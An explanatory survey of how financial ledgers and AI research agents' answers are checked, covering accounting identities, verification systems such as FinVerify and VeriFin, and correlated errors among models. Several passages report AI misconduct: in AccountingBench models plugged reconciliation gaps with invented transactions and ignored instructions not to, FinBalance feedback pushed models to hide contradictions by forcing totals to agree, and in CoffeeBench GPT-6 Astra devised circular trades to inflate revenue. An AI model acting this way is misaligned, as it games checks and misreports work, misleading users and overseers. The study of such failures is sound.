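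## Financial statements and ledgers checked by accounting identities

Bookkeepers build a kind of conservation law into business records. In *double entry*, they record every transaction as a *debit* to one account and an equal *credit* to another. Debits increase assets and expenses and reduce debts, income and the owners' stake. Credits do the opposite. When a firm buys a machine for cash, for example, the bookkeeper debits equipment and credits cash.

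Total debits must equal total credits. A *trial balance* tests this by listing every account's balance and comparing the debit total with the credit total. This takes one addition per account, while redoing the books means going back to every invoice and receipt.

### A ledger that is out by 900

Suppose a new firm has four transactions in its first month. The owner puts in 20,000 dollars, a client pays 9,000 for work, and the firm pays 2,000 in rent and 5,400 for equipment. The first column below shows the correct balances. The others show the balances after four mistakes in recording the equipment purchase.

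| Account | Correct | 4,500 on one side | Wrong account | Purchase omitted | 4,500 on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 21,600 | 21,600 | 21,600 | 27,000 | 22,500 |
| Equipment | 5,400 | 4,500 | 0 | 0 | 4,500 |
| Rent | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Repairs | 0 | 0 | 5,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Total debits | 29,000 | 28,100 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| Total credits (owner's capital and sales) | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |

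In the first mistake, the bookkeeper takes 5,400 from cash but enters the equipment as 4,500. The debits total 900 less than the credits. Because 900 is a multiple of nine, swapped digits are a likely cause.

The other three mistakes leave the books balanced. If the bookkeeper records the equipment as a repair, profit drops from 7,000 to 1,600. If they omit the purchase, the ledger shows 5,400 too much cash and no equipment. If they enter 4,500 on both sides, cash is 900 too high and equipment 900 too low.

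Most accounting software rejects entries whose total debits and credits differ, so a model that posts entries through such software can't make the first mistake, but it can still make the other three.

A bank statement would expose the last two, because the bank holds 21,600 dollars. Comparing the ledger with an outside record is called *reconciliation*. The statement wouldn't expose the wrong account, because the cash figure is correct in that case. Mindweave's *Why Your Test Data Doesn't Balance* lists other relations between records, such as the rule that a payment can't exceed its invoice.

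### Links between the three statements

Outsiders rarely have access to a company's ledger, but they can often read its financial statements. The *income statement* subtracts expenses from revenue to give net income, here 9,000 − 2,000 = 7,000. The *balance sheet* lists what the company owns and owes on a given date. The *cash flow statement* explains the change in cash. Several identities connect them:

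- Assets equal liabilities plus equity, the owners' stake. The firm has 27,000 dollars in assets and no debts, and its equity is the owner's 20,000 plus the 7,000 profit.
- Opening cash plus the net change equals closing cash, which must match the balance sheet. The firm earned 7,000, spent 5,400 on equipment and received 20,000 from its owner, so its cash rose from zero to 21,600.
- Net income on the income statement equals the net income from which the cash flow statement usually starts.
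- Retained earnings, the profits kept in the company, rise by net income minus dividends. Share buybacks and other items can complicate this.

The ledger with the wrong account also passes all of these checks. Its assets of 21,600 equal its equity, which is 20,000 plus a profit of 1,600.

### How many errors the identities catch

Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, measured how well accounting identities work as checks on the annual reports of 43 large American companies. Panda made 1,942 altered versions of the companies' statements, each with one number changed, nearly always by between 0.5% and 20%. A rule-based checker then tested 15 relations, including 11 sums within one statement and four links between statements.

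| Kind of error | Errors | Caught | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between statements | 738 | 738 | 100% |
| One number changed by a set percentage | 172 | 55 | 32.0% |
| Sum within a statement | 516 | 160 | 31.0% |
| Year-over-year comparison | 516 | 73 | 14.2% |
| All | 1,942 | 1,026 | 52.8% |

The checker raised no false alarms on the 43 unaltered sets of statements, but Panda had prepared the data to ensure this. Panda discarded companies with inconsistent figures, filled in some missing figures so that they fitted exactly, and restricted the checker to relations that held in the prepared data. The lack of false alarms therefore doesn't show how often the checker would reject a sound report from another source.

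The checker caught all 738 errors in links between statements. Each one changed either net income or closing cash, and both figures appear on two statements, so the checker only had to compare two copies of the same number. It missed most year-over-year errors because few of the 15 relations involve figures from the previous year.

With a tolerance of 0.01%, the checker caught small errors about as often as large ones. Even a 0.5% change is 50 times that tolerance, so detection depended on whether the altered number appeared in one of the 15 relations. The checker caught almost any change to a number that did, but missed even 20% errors in the other numbers. Error size began to matter at looser tolerances, and the share of errors caught fell to 38.6% at a tolerance of 1% and to 21.5% at 5%.

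A broken identity also doesn't show which number is wrong. If assets differ from liabilities plus equity, any of the three could be wrong. The checker identified the faulty line for 62.6% of the errors it caught.

### Why 30 relations were worse than 15

Panda then extended the checker to 30 relations. The extended checker caught every error but also rejected every unaltered set of statements, so its verdicts could not distinguish altered statements from unaltered ones.

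The added relations were true only of complete statements, and the data left out many lines. One rule required capital expenditure to equal all cash used for investing, which also includes acquisitions and purchases of securities. On correct data, the two sides could differ by more than 1,000%. Similarly, Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory add up to 18.2 billion dollars, while its total current assets are 35.0 billion. The simplified statements leave out the items that make up the other 16.8 billion, such as prepaid expenses.

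A rule that allows for missing lines has to be weaker. For example, the checker could require only that the listed current assets add up to no more than the total. Cisco's correct figures would pass, but so would an inventory figure 16 billion dollars too high.

### Language models with a checklist

A reader who knows accounting can tell an omitted line from an error, so a language model might do better than fixed rules. Panda gave fourteen models 105 of the sets, 43 unaltered and 62 containing an error. The models were all older than the leading models of late 2026, and the prompt guided them through a list of relations to check.

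Nine of the fourteen models flagged between 95% and 100% of the unaltered statements. GPT-4.1, for instance, flagged 41 of the 43. In 39 of those cases, it correctly calculated a difference between the visible numbers but mistook an omitted line for an error, so a calculator would not have helped.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model to raise no false alarms, and it caught all 62 errors. But some of the altered numbers were easy to spot, such as when a 0.5% change turned 532 million into 534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered numbers as a real report would, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 79.0% of the errors, still without a false alarm. The test included only 43 unaltered sets, so the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%. Two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, flagged every unaltered set, so users can't assume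 a newer version will raise as few false alarms.

Panda warns that the prompt may have caused many of the false alarms. The prompt's checklist had models check whether cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets, which is one of the relations that fail when lines are missing. Panda also wrote a prompt that tells models not to assume the visible lines are complete, but has not yet compared the models using it. The results therefore describe how the models behaved under one prompt and don't rank their general ability. MiniMax M2.5 flagged every unaltered set even without the checklist, but Panda didn't try this with the other models.

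The injected errors were also simpler than many real ones. Someone who falsifies accounts can change several numbers together so that the identities still hold.

### AccountingBench

A model's bookkeeping is harder to check than its reading of finished statements, because the model writes the records that the checker tests. In 2025 the research company Penrose published AccountingBench, in which models closed the books of a real software company month by month. Closing the books means recording the month's transactions in the right accounts and reconciling the balances with outside records. The models could query the data and write their own programs, and the ledger already contained eight months of past transactions for them to follow.

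In the main results quoted in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a certified accountant's after the first month. By the end, balances were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars. Penrose's chart somewhat overstates the models' accuracy because it shows only the best of three runs for each.

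Members of the Penrose team explained how the errors built up in a discussion on frontpage, a copy of the forum Hacker News. Each month started from the ledger the model had left the month before. In one case, the opening balance of a bank account differed from the bank's figure by more than $100,000. Models in that position tended either to do nothing or to make a first pass without removing duplicate entries, which made the next month's starting ledger even worse. The team cleared the models' context every month, so an overlong context can't fully explain the errors.

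The models nevertheless kept passing the reconciliation checks, which compared each account with its statement and allowed a difference if the model could list the pending transactions that explained it. When the figures didn't agree, some models covered the difference with invented or unrelated transactions. One wrote in its log that it would "find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". Explicit instructions not to do this reduced it at first, but the models eventually ignored them.

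Human bookkeepers do this too, and call such an entry a *plug*. A plug is easy to find because many combinations of transactions can give the same total. Thirty past transactions can be combined in more than a billion ways. If they average 2,000 dollars, every combination totals between 0 and 60,000 dollars, a range that contains only about six million different amounts in cents. Most differences near the middle of that range will therefore match many combinations to the cent.

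A stronger check would match the transactions one by one. A payment that is pending at the end of March should appear on the bank's April statement with the same amount and payee. An invented payment will never appear, and an old one will already be on an earlier statement.

### Replaying a model's entries

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invoices, contracts and bank statements from fictional businesses. The models had to write the ledger entries and then report the final balance sheet. A program also applied each model's entries to the opening balances to calculate the resulting balance sheet.

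The balance sheet a model reported often differed from the one its entries implied. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the correct balance sheet in 47.3% of cases, but it reported the correct one in only 6.7%. Comparing the two sheets exposes this kind of mistake without an answer key. But adding up the entries takes so little work that a program might as well produce the balance sheet itself.

Agreement between the two is weak evidence that they are right. GPT-5's two scores were almost equal, but both were only about 46%, the highest reported score of the six models. Grok 4.3 supplied only 40% of the expected entries, and its balance sheets were mostly consistent with that incomplete set. The purchase omitted from the small ledger is an example of the same problem.

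Tumpati and colleagues also gave the comparison to three of the models. For example, they might tell a model that it had reported current assets of $48,500 when its entries implied $51,300. After one chance to revise, the models reported the correct balance sheet 30 to 33 percentage points more often.

The feedback made the models worse at handling sets of documents that contradicted each other, where the right response was to report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet. The share of contradictions they identified correctly fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5, though Gemini's drop could be due to chance. The feedback pointed only to differences between totals, so it encouraged the models to make the totals agree. As in AccountingBench, a model trying to pass a check on totals may hide the problem that the check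 should reveal.

### Balanced entries in the wrong account

Current models do very well on short, clearly defined bookkeeping tasks. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, gave simplified accounting tasks to 12 junior accountants, who scored about 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Kurkiewicz (2026), in *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, reports a software vendor's test on one quarter of its own books. GLM 5.2 processed 59 transactions for $2.73, and its value-added tax figure was 7 pence off the one people had prepared. Errors that cancel out or don't affect the tax don't show up in a net total, so the test also scored six details of every transaction.

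Longer tasks leave more room for judgment. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks set at fictional companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria. The scores probably understate how well models do ordinary work, because the designers selected material on which three earlier models had done badly.

One of the practice tasks shows that a reconciliation can succeed even when the books are wrong. A firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense instead of as costs advanced on a client's behalf, which are an asset. The model Muse Spark 1.1 found that the ledger account for such advances and the detailed list behind it both stood at zero, and concluded that they agreed and the ledger needed no correction. But the account was at zero only because the fees had been misclassified. The rule for classifying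 them was in a document the model never opened.

The right account can also depend on a company's practices, so *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) treats the entry the organisation recorded as the correct answer. A simple rule can reject any account that isn't on the company's list. Public Accountant reports that the software company Digits reduced wrongly coded transactions this way. In the small ledger, that rule would catch an invented account but not equipment wrongly coded as repairs.

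As models improve, mistakes of this kind make up a larger share of the errors that remain. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) asked agents to build financial spreadsheets and sorted the causes of their wrong results. Among the Claude and GPT agents, misreading or poor professional judgment caused 85% of the faulty attempts, and errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13%. Among the weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer building errors, but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgment. Identities mainly catch building errors, so they probably catch a smaller share of the stronger agents' errors.

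### Real trades that mislead

A ledger that records every transaction correctly can still be misleading. Suppose a trader sells coffee that cost 6,000 dollars to another firm for 10,000, then buys it back for 10,000. The trader still has the same coffee and the same cash, but its books show an extra 10,000 dollars of sales and 4,000 of profit. Every entry balances, every payment appears on the bank statement, and the three financial statements agree.

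In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents ran a simulated coffee supply chain for 90 days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that inflated revenue or net income. These trades went through only if the other side agreed, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused them. To detect such trades, an auditor would have to trace the goods or compare the trader's sales with its later purchases from the same firm.

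## Financial research agents that take figures from company filings

Accounting identities can expose errors in a ledger a model has written. But a research agent usually works with accounts a company has already published, so most of its mistakes come from taking the wrong figures from them. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced each of 190 wrong answers by such agents to its earliest cause.

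| Earliest cause | Wrong answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% |
| Wrong definition, method or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Figures that can't be compared, for example because their units differ | 8 | 4.2% |
| Wrong or unavailable period | 3 | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic, sign or accounting identity | 2 | 1.1% |

Repeating the agents' arithmetic would have exposed very few of these errors. One agent, for example, looked up the wrong income table for Walmart and reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%.

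The answers come from the benchmark described in Snorkel AI's *Finance Reasoning*. Its 79 questions, written with financial experts, require an average of 12 steps of reasoning and database queries. The dataset dates from 2025, so the agents are much less capable than current ones.

The shares in the table are rough, because Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the category for each answer in a single call and nobody checked its choices. But arithmetic could be a major cause only if the model had put dozens of arithmetic errors in other categories.

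### A correct division with the wrong denominator

For one question, the agent had to assess how significant the Resource Industries segment is to Caterpillar. It divided the segment's revenue by the company's total revenue and answered 19.1%. It should have divided by the combined revenue of the reportable segments, which it had also retrieved, to get 17.5%.

The two totals differ mainly because Caterpillar's segments sell to one another. In its results for the fourth quarter of 2024, Caterpillar (2025) lists these sales, in millions of dollars:

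| Segment | Sales and revenues | Of which to other segments |
|---|---|---|
| Construction Industries | 6,003 | 44 |
| Resource Industries | 2,962 | 96 |
| Energy & Transportation | 7,649 | 1,133 |
| Financial Products | 1,024 | 0 |
| Sum of the four | 17,638 | 1,273 |
| Whole company | 16,215 | 0 |

Resource Industries made up 18.3% of the company's revenue in that quarter, but 16.8% of the four segments' combined revenue. As shares of the company's revenue, the four segments add up to 108.8%.

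The arithmetic is correct in both calculations, so the mistake is a specification error, and careful readers could disagree about it. Leaving out the segment's internal sales and dividing by the company's revenue gives a third defensible figure, 17.7%. A checker can reject 19.1% only if it has a definition of the requested share.

### How FinVerify reaches a verdict

Large American companies file their accounts with machine-readable tags in a format called XBRL. The tags state what each number measures, and for which company, period and unit. A filing can also declare which tagged items add up to which totals. FinVerify, the system that Guan and colleagues built, relies on this information where it exists. It works in four steps:

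1. A language model lists the figures behind the agent's answer. For each one, it copies a quote from the evidence and records details such as the period, unit and company.
2. Ordinary code discards any quote that doesn't appear in the evidence or doesn't contain the figure.
3. Fixed rules decide which checks apply. Every numerical answer needs a source check, while a check on publication dates applies only if the question sets a cut-off date. Other checks cover comparability, arithmetic and financial definitions.
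4. The program accepts the answer if every applicable check passes, and rejects it if any check proves a violation. Otherwise it abstains.

The second step stops the model from supporting an answer with an invented quote, but the model can still attach the wrong year to a real quote. Guan and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

In one example, a model was asked for Texas Instruments' total current assets in fiscal 2025 and answered 8,946 million dollars. FinVerify's language model reconstructed this as 3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102. All four figures are in the filing, they belong to the same company and year, and the sum is right. But the filing lists five components, and the missing one is inventory, at 4,804 million. The correct total is 13,750 million, so FinVerify rejected the answer.

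### FinVerify against a model judge

Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with a language model that simply judged whether each answer was correct. The first set of answers below includes the 190 wrong answers from the error study. The second contains totals from tagged filings, and the third is a small selection from FinanceBench, an established set of questions about filings.

| Answers | Checker | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Undecided |
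|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 by agents | FinVerify | 21 | 135 | 69 | 65 | 67 |
| | Judge | 120 | 69 | 155 | 12 | 1 |
| 600 on tagged filings | FinVerify | 1 | 94 | 484 | 17 | 4 |
| | Judge | 4 | 92 | 254 | 247 | 3 |
| 67 from FinanceBench | FinVerify | 4 | 11 | 29 | 6 | 17 |
| | Judge | 10 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 0 |

FinVerify accepted far fewer of the agents' wrong answers than the judge did. But it accepted only 90 answers, and 21 of those (23%) were wrong. A user would still have to review the other 267. About a third of its rejections were false alarms, compared with 15% of the judge's.

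The results on tagged filings are much better. FinVerify accepted one wrong answer in 596 decisions. Most of those answers were correct, so a more informative measure is the share of wrong answers it rejected, which was 94 of the 95 it decided. The judge also rejected nearly all the wrong answers, but it rejected almost half of the correct ones too.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge. Guan and colleagues point out that it had a fixed prompt and less evidence. It had no access to the filing tables behind the agents' answers or the full filings behind the other two sets. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also much weaker than current leading models. A stronger judge with the same documents and tools might do far better.

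FinVerify's results on the agents' answers may also overstate how well it works, because its designers derived the error categories from the 190 wrong answers in that set. They have not tested the groups of checks separately, so it's unclear which ones contribute most to its results. But on FinanceBench, FinVerify may be better than the table shows, because one of the four "wrong" answers it accepted was 20.0, where the reference answer was "approximately $20 billion".

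### VeriFin recomputes the answer from tagged facts

The 600 questions on tagged filings come from *VeriFin*, an earlier project in which Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026) removed totals from companies' financial statements and asked models to calculate them. For example, Apple's total operating expenses for fiscal 2025 are $62,151 million, the sum of $34,550 million in research and development costs and $27,601 million in selling and administrative costs.

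To check an answer, a language model proposes a formula and lists the figures it needs. The formula must come from the question, the filing's declared sums, the filing's text or a prepared list of financial definitions. A program then takes the values from the tagged facts for the right period and unit, and a solver tests whether the answer agrees with them to within half a unit in the last reported place. An agent that gave the previous year's total of 57,467 million would fail this check.

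VeriFin checks an answer by recomputing it, so it doesn't save work the way Freivalds' test does. The arithmetic is trivial, and most of the effort goes into finding the right figures and formula. VeriFin repeats this step itself, which makes its check independent of the answer.

Hall and colleagues tested answers from six models on three sets of questions. VeriFin accepted no answer that they could show was wrong. The evidence is strongest for the tagged filings, but the questions about those filings were built from the same declared sums that VeriFin uses as formulas. For FinanceBench, the researchers added 19 definitions specific to that benchmark, but VeriFin still reached a verdict on only 49% to 82% of the answers, depending on the model that wrote them.

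False alarms become more important as the answering model improves. GPT-5.5 answered nearly all of the tagged-filing questions correctly. VeriFin rejected 40 of GPT-5.5's 600 answers, but 37 of the 40 were correct. Some false alarms happened because VeriFin chose the wrong figure. In one case it compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with facts from fiscal 2026, and in another it treated property and equipment after depreciation as the amount before depreciation.

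FinVerify uses a similar method for tagged facts. Guan and colleagues reused VeriFin's stored answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 but didn't compare the two systems. On the 600 tagged-filing questions, VeriFin accepted no wrong answers and raised 46 false alarms, while FinVerify accepted one wrong answer and raised 17 false alarms. This comparison is approximate because the number of wrong answers differs slightly between the two papers.

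VeriFin can also give a model feedback that identifies the filed figure or formula its answer contradicts. With this feedback, Qwen3-30B corrected 46.3% of its rejected answers on the first retry, compared with 6.5% when it was only asked to try again. The two rates come from different groups of answers, so the benefit may be larger or smaller than the gap between them. The feedback can also contain the right figures, so a corrected answer may come more from the checker than from the model.

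### Proof-Carrying Numbers ties each figure to a record

Checking takes much less work if the agent cites the source of each number. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a protocol for this, developed at the World Bank. When the agent looks something up, the database returns a record with an identifier, the name of the statistic, the country, the year and the value. The agent has to attach the identifier to the number in its answer. The program that displays the answer then looks up the record and marks the number as verified only if the values match.

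Checking each number takes one lookup and one comparison. The agent can't fake the mark by writing a tick or the word "verified", because only the display program can add it. Numbers that lack an identifier still appear, but unmarked, so the user knows they are unconfirmed.

A matching rule that requires exact equality raises a false alarm when the model rounds a figure correctly. In Solatorio's example, the database gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, and the model writes 5.69%. Solatorio also allows a rule that rounds both numbers before comparing them. If that rule rounds to whole numbers, it accepts 6% for a recorded 5.7%, as intended. But it would also accept 6.4%, because 6.4 and 5.7 both round to 6. A safer rule would round only the recorded value and require the displayed number to equal the result.

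The protocol doesn't check the sentence around the number. If the agent wrote that Vietnam's economy grew by 5.69% and attached the Philippine record, the number would still match. A user could notice the mistake by opening the record's details, but the mark itself would be misleading.

The protocol also does not yet cover ratios and other calculated values. Caterpillar's 19.1% and 17.5% would both stay unmarked, because neither is stored in a record. Solatorio suggests extending the protocol to formulas whose inputs are all verified. That would confirm the division, but not whether the denominator was the right one for the question.

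### Right number, wrong account

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents copy a number correctly but misstate what it refers to, which the paper calls a "right number, wrong account" error. In one example, GPT-6 Astra had to find how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. It answered 256, which a filing lists as the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

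NumTrace applies three separate tests to each number. The first checks whether the digits and arithmetic match the source. The second checks whether the number has the right company or group, concept, period and unit. The third checks whether the cited document is authoritative and supports the claim. The 256 shares pass the first test and fail the other two.

Small differences in wording can cause the same kind of error. Claude Opus 5.5 gave ExxonMobil's debt due within a year as 4,892 million dollars, which covers only the long-term debt due in that period. The correct figure of 4,955 million also includes 63 million of bank loans. In another case, Claude read a column of dollars as thousands of dollars and reported 542 dollars as 0.54 million.

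The benchmark has 540 questions about financial statements, executives' deferred pay, and Form 13F, on which large investment managers report their holdings. The table shows results for the numbers the researchers could score.

| Agent | Digits and arithmetic correct | Right number, wrong account: all filings | Financial statements | Form 13F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 6.2% | 1.8% | 18.2% |
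| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 14.9% | 5.4% | 34.3% |

These newer models show the same broad pattern as the 190 wrong answers. They rarely miscopy or miscalculate, and most of their remaining errors concern what a number refers to. This is partly due to the study's definition of a "right number, wrong account" error, which also includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without those cases, these errors still make up 54% to 72% of each agent's failures.

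Questions about groups of investment firms were the hardest. About 91% of the numbers had correct digits and arithmetic, but fewer than half referred to the right thing. A common mistake was to report one firm's holding as the group's total. The filings don't show next to each row which firms count towards the total, so an agent has to know the form's rules. Only nine groups were usable, so the exact rates are uncertain.

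The agents could also make only six searches per question, each returning five passages, and had no other tools. In a separate test with standard queries, searches of this size found all the necessary passages for only 10% of questions about a manager's three largest holdings. Agents that can search freely may therefore make fewer of these errors.

### The unit check on share holdings

Dividing the value of a holding by the number of shares usually shows whether an agent has misread the units on Form 13F. Managers reported values in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023, and in dollars from that date, so an agent that applies the wrong rule is off by a factor of 1,000. For example, Jefferies reported a holding of 781,593 Alphabet shares with a value of 245,263,869. That is about $314 per share if the value is in dollars, but an implausible $314,000 if it is in thousands.

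Zhu and colleagues found 13 quarterly reports in which share prices implied a different unit from the one the rule required, perhaps because the managers had used the wrong unit. The benchmark's reference answers follow the rule in those cases, so an agent that noticed the implausible price and corrected for it could fail.

### Checking the meaning produces its own errors

Deciding automatically what a number refers to is difficult. An early version of NumTrace's scorer marked only 70.8% of Claude's numbers as referring to the right thing. After the researchers fixed faults in the scorer, the figure for the same answers rose to 93.8%. In one sample of 224 failures from before the fixes, 172 were scorer errors.

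A financial analyst then checked 360 numbers against the filings. The review suggests that about 20% of the final scorer's rejections on meaning are false alarms and about 5% of its acceptances are wrong.

A check on the final answer alone would miss 37 cases in which the agent's number matched the reference answer but came from the wrong place, usually a document for the wrong year. One agent used Apple's statement for fiscal 2024 instead of 2022 to find the limit on how much salary executives could defer, but its answer of 50% was correct because the limit was the same in both years.

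NumTrace relies on reference answers that the researchers prepared in advance, so it can test agents but can't check an answer to a user's new question. A live version would have to identify the right company, period and concept itself, as VeriFin tries to do.

### When there is only text and a table

Many documents have no tags. Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify on two sets of questions, FinQA and TAT-QA, that supply only a passage and a table. Of the wrong numerical answers, it caught few:

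| Evidence | Wrong numerical answers | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged filings | 96 | 94 | 1 |
| FinQA | 93 | 25 | 49 |
| TAT-QA | 54 | 4 | 43 |

FinVerify abstained on the rest. On TAT-QA, 92.1% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 90.9% of all numerical answers, so the check added very little. The judge caught more of the wrong answers, 67 on FinQA and 39 on TAT-QA, but it also rejected well over half of the correct ones in each set.

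The Texas Instruments answer shows why tags matter so much. Its total left out inventory but passed every check except the one against the company's declared sum. With only a passage and a table, a checker can confirm that the numbers are present and the arithmetic is right, but it may have no authoritative source for which rows belong in the total.

People can write rules to replace missing tags, as Zhu and colleagues did for tables of executives' deferred pay, where the figures they needed had no tags. Across the benchmark, they listed 216 rules that affect the reference answers. Of these, 22 follow an outside authority and 194 are their own design choices. A programmer who worked only from the written rules reproduced 443 of 444 sampled answers. This is good evidence that the rules are clear, but another reasonable set of rules would give some different answers.

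Users can also put the definition in the question. When a question states its own formula, FinVerify checks the agent's calculation against that formula instead of a standard one. If the user had asked for Resource Industries' share of the combined revenue of Caterpillar's reportable segments, a checker would have had a reason to reject 19.1%.

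## Long agent runs with many checks

Agents often work through many steps, as in financial research, so even a small error rate per step adds up. Suppose a run has 40 steps, the agent gets each one wrong with probability 1%, and any error spoils the final result. All 40 steps are right with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of runs fail.

If a checker tests every step and the agent correctly redoes each wrong step the checker rejects, only the errors the checker misses remain.

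| Coverage of the check | Undetected errors per step | Runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 1% | 33% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 18% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.4% |

False alarms add up in the same way. A checker that rejects 1% of correct steps interrupts 33% of the runs that contain no error. If it also catches 99% of wrong steps, half of its rejections are false alarms, because correct steps are 99 times as common as wrong ones.

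The extra work an alarm causes depends on how much the agent redoes. If it redoes only the rejected step, alarms add less than one step to the average run. If it starts over after each alarm, the average rises from 40 steps to 62.

A single check of the final result, also with 99% coverage and a 1% false-alarm rate, is almost as safe. About 0.5% of the results it accepts are wrong. But it rejects a third of all runs, so the agent needs about 60 steps per accepted result.

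### When errors are not independent

These figures are based on the assumptions that errors at different steps are independent, that the checker is equally likely to miss any of them, and that every repair is correct. Any of these can be false in practice.

If errors are not independent, an error rate of 1% per step could mean that anywhere from 1% to 40% of unchecked runs fail. It would be 1% if the agent misreads the task in one run in a hundred and then gets every step wrong, and 40% if no run contains more than one error. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* makes the general point that the probabilities for separate steps don't determine the probability that all of them are right.

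An error that a check misses also weakens later checks. The next steps may calculate correctly from the wrong number and pass, as when each month's bookkeeping started from the previous month's faulty ledger. Only a check against the original data can catch the error.

A second check helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Two independent checks that each catch half of all errors together miss a quarter of them, which cuts the share of failed runs from 18% with one check to 9.5%. If both checks miss the same errors, the share stays at 18%.

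Repairs can fail too, especially if the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts a result. Suppose the agent gets a hard step right only 10% of the time. With 50% coverage, 82% of the results that the checker eventually accepts are wrong, compared with 8% at 99% coverage.

### Programs written independently

When no formal check is available, a common substitute is to ask a second model, or the same model several times, and trust the answer if the results agree. This recomputation saves no work, and it is useful only if separate attempts rarely make the same mistake.

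Engineers had the same hope for human programmers. In *N-version programming*, several people separately write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 programs written by students at two universities. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

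Each program first had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Some proponents of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately.

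Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has radius 5, while the circle through all three has radius 13. A faulty program would report that these points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by agents from several companies.

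Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the failures by individual programs, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. Voting did little to prevent failures from the common mistake. The 95th percentile was 429 failures for single programs and 419 for groups of three.

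Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The figure was less than 30% when one model had written all the programs. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. Shared failures were more common on extreme inputs.

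### Shared errors among models

Models also share errors when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices, and 42% of the time on another, compared with 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

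Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. On average the models were right 92% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been wrong in about 1.8% of cases, but it was wrong in 6.7%.

The correlation between two models' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. For the three models here, it averaged 0.56. Hossain and colleagues estimate that n models with average correlation ρ provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. By this estimate, the three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to 3.5. The formula doesn't predict how accurate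 a vote will be.

Suppose a second model reviews the 40-step run, its errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the first model's, and the two give the same wrong result whenever both make an error. The second model would catch only about 44% of the errors, and 20% of runs would still fail.

That is probably too pessimistic for arithmetic, because two wrong numbers often differ. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models was unanimously wrong on none of 530 maths problems and on 6 of 198 difficult science questions. Four of those six were genuine errors, and in each the models shared a convention or assumption, such as stating an energy per mole. Agreement therefore seems better evidence against computation errors than against specification errors.

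Law questions depend more on interpretation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

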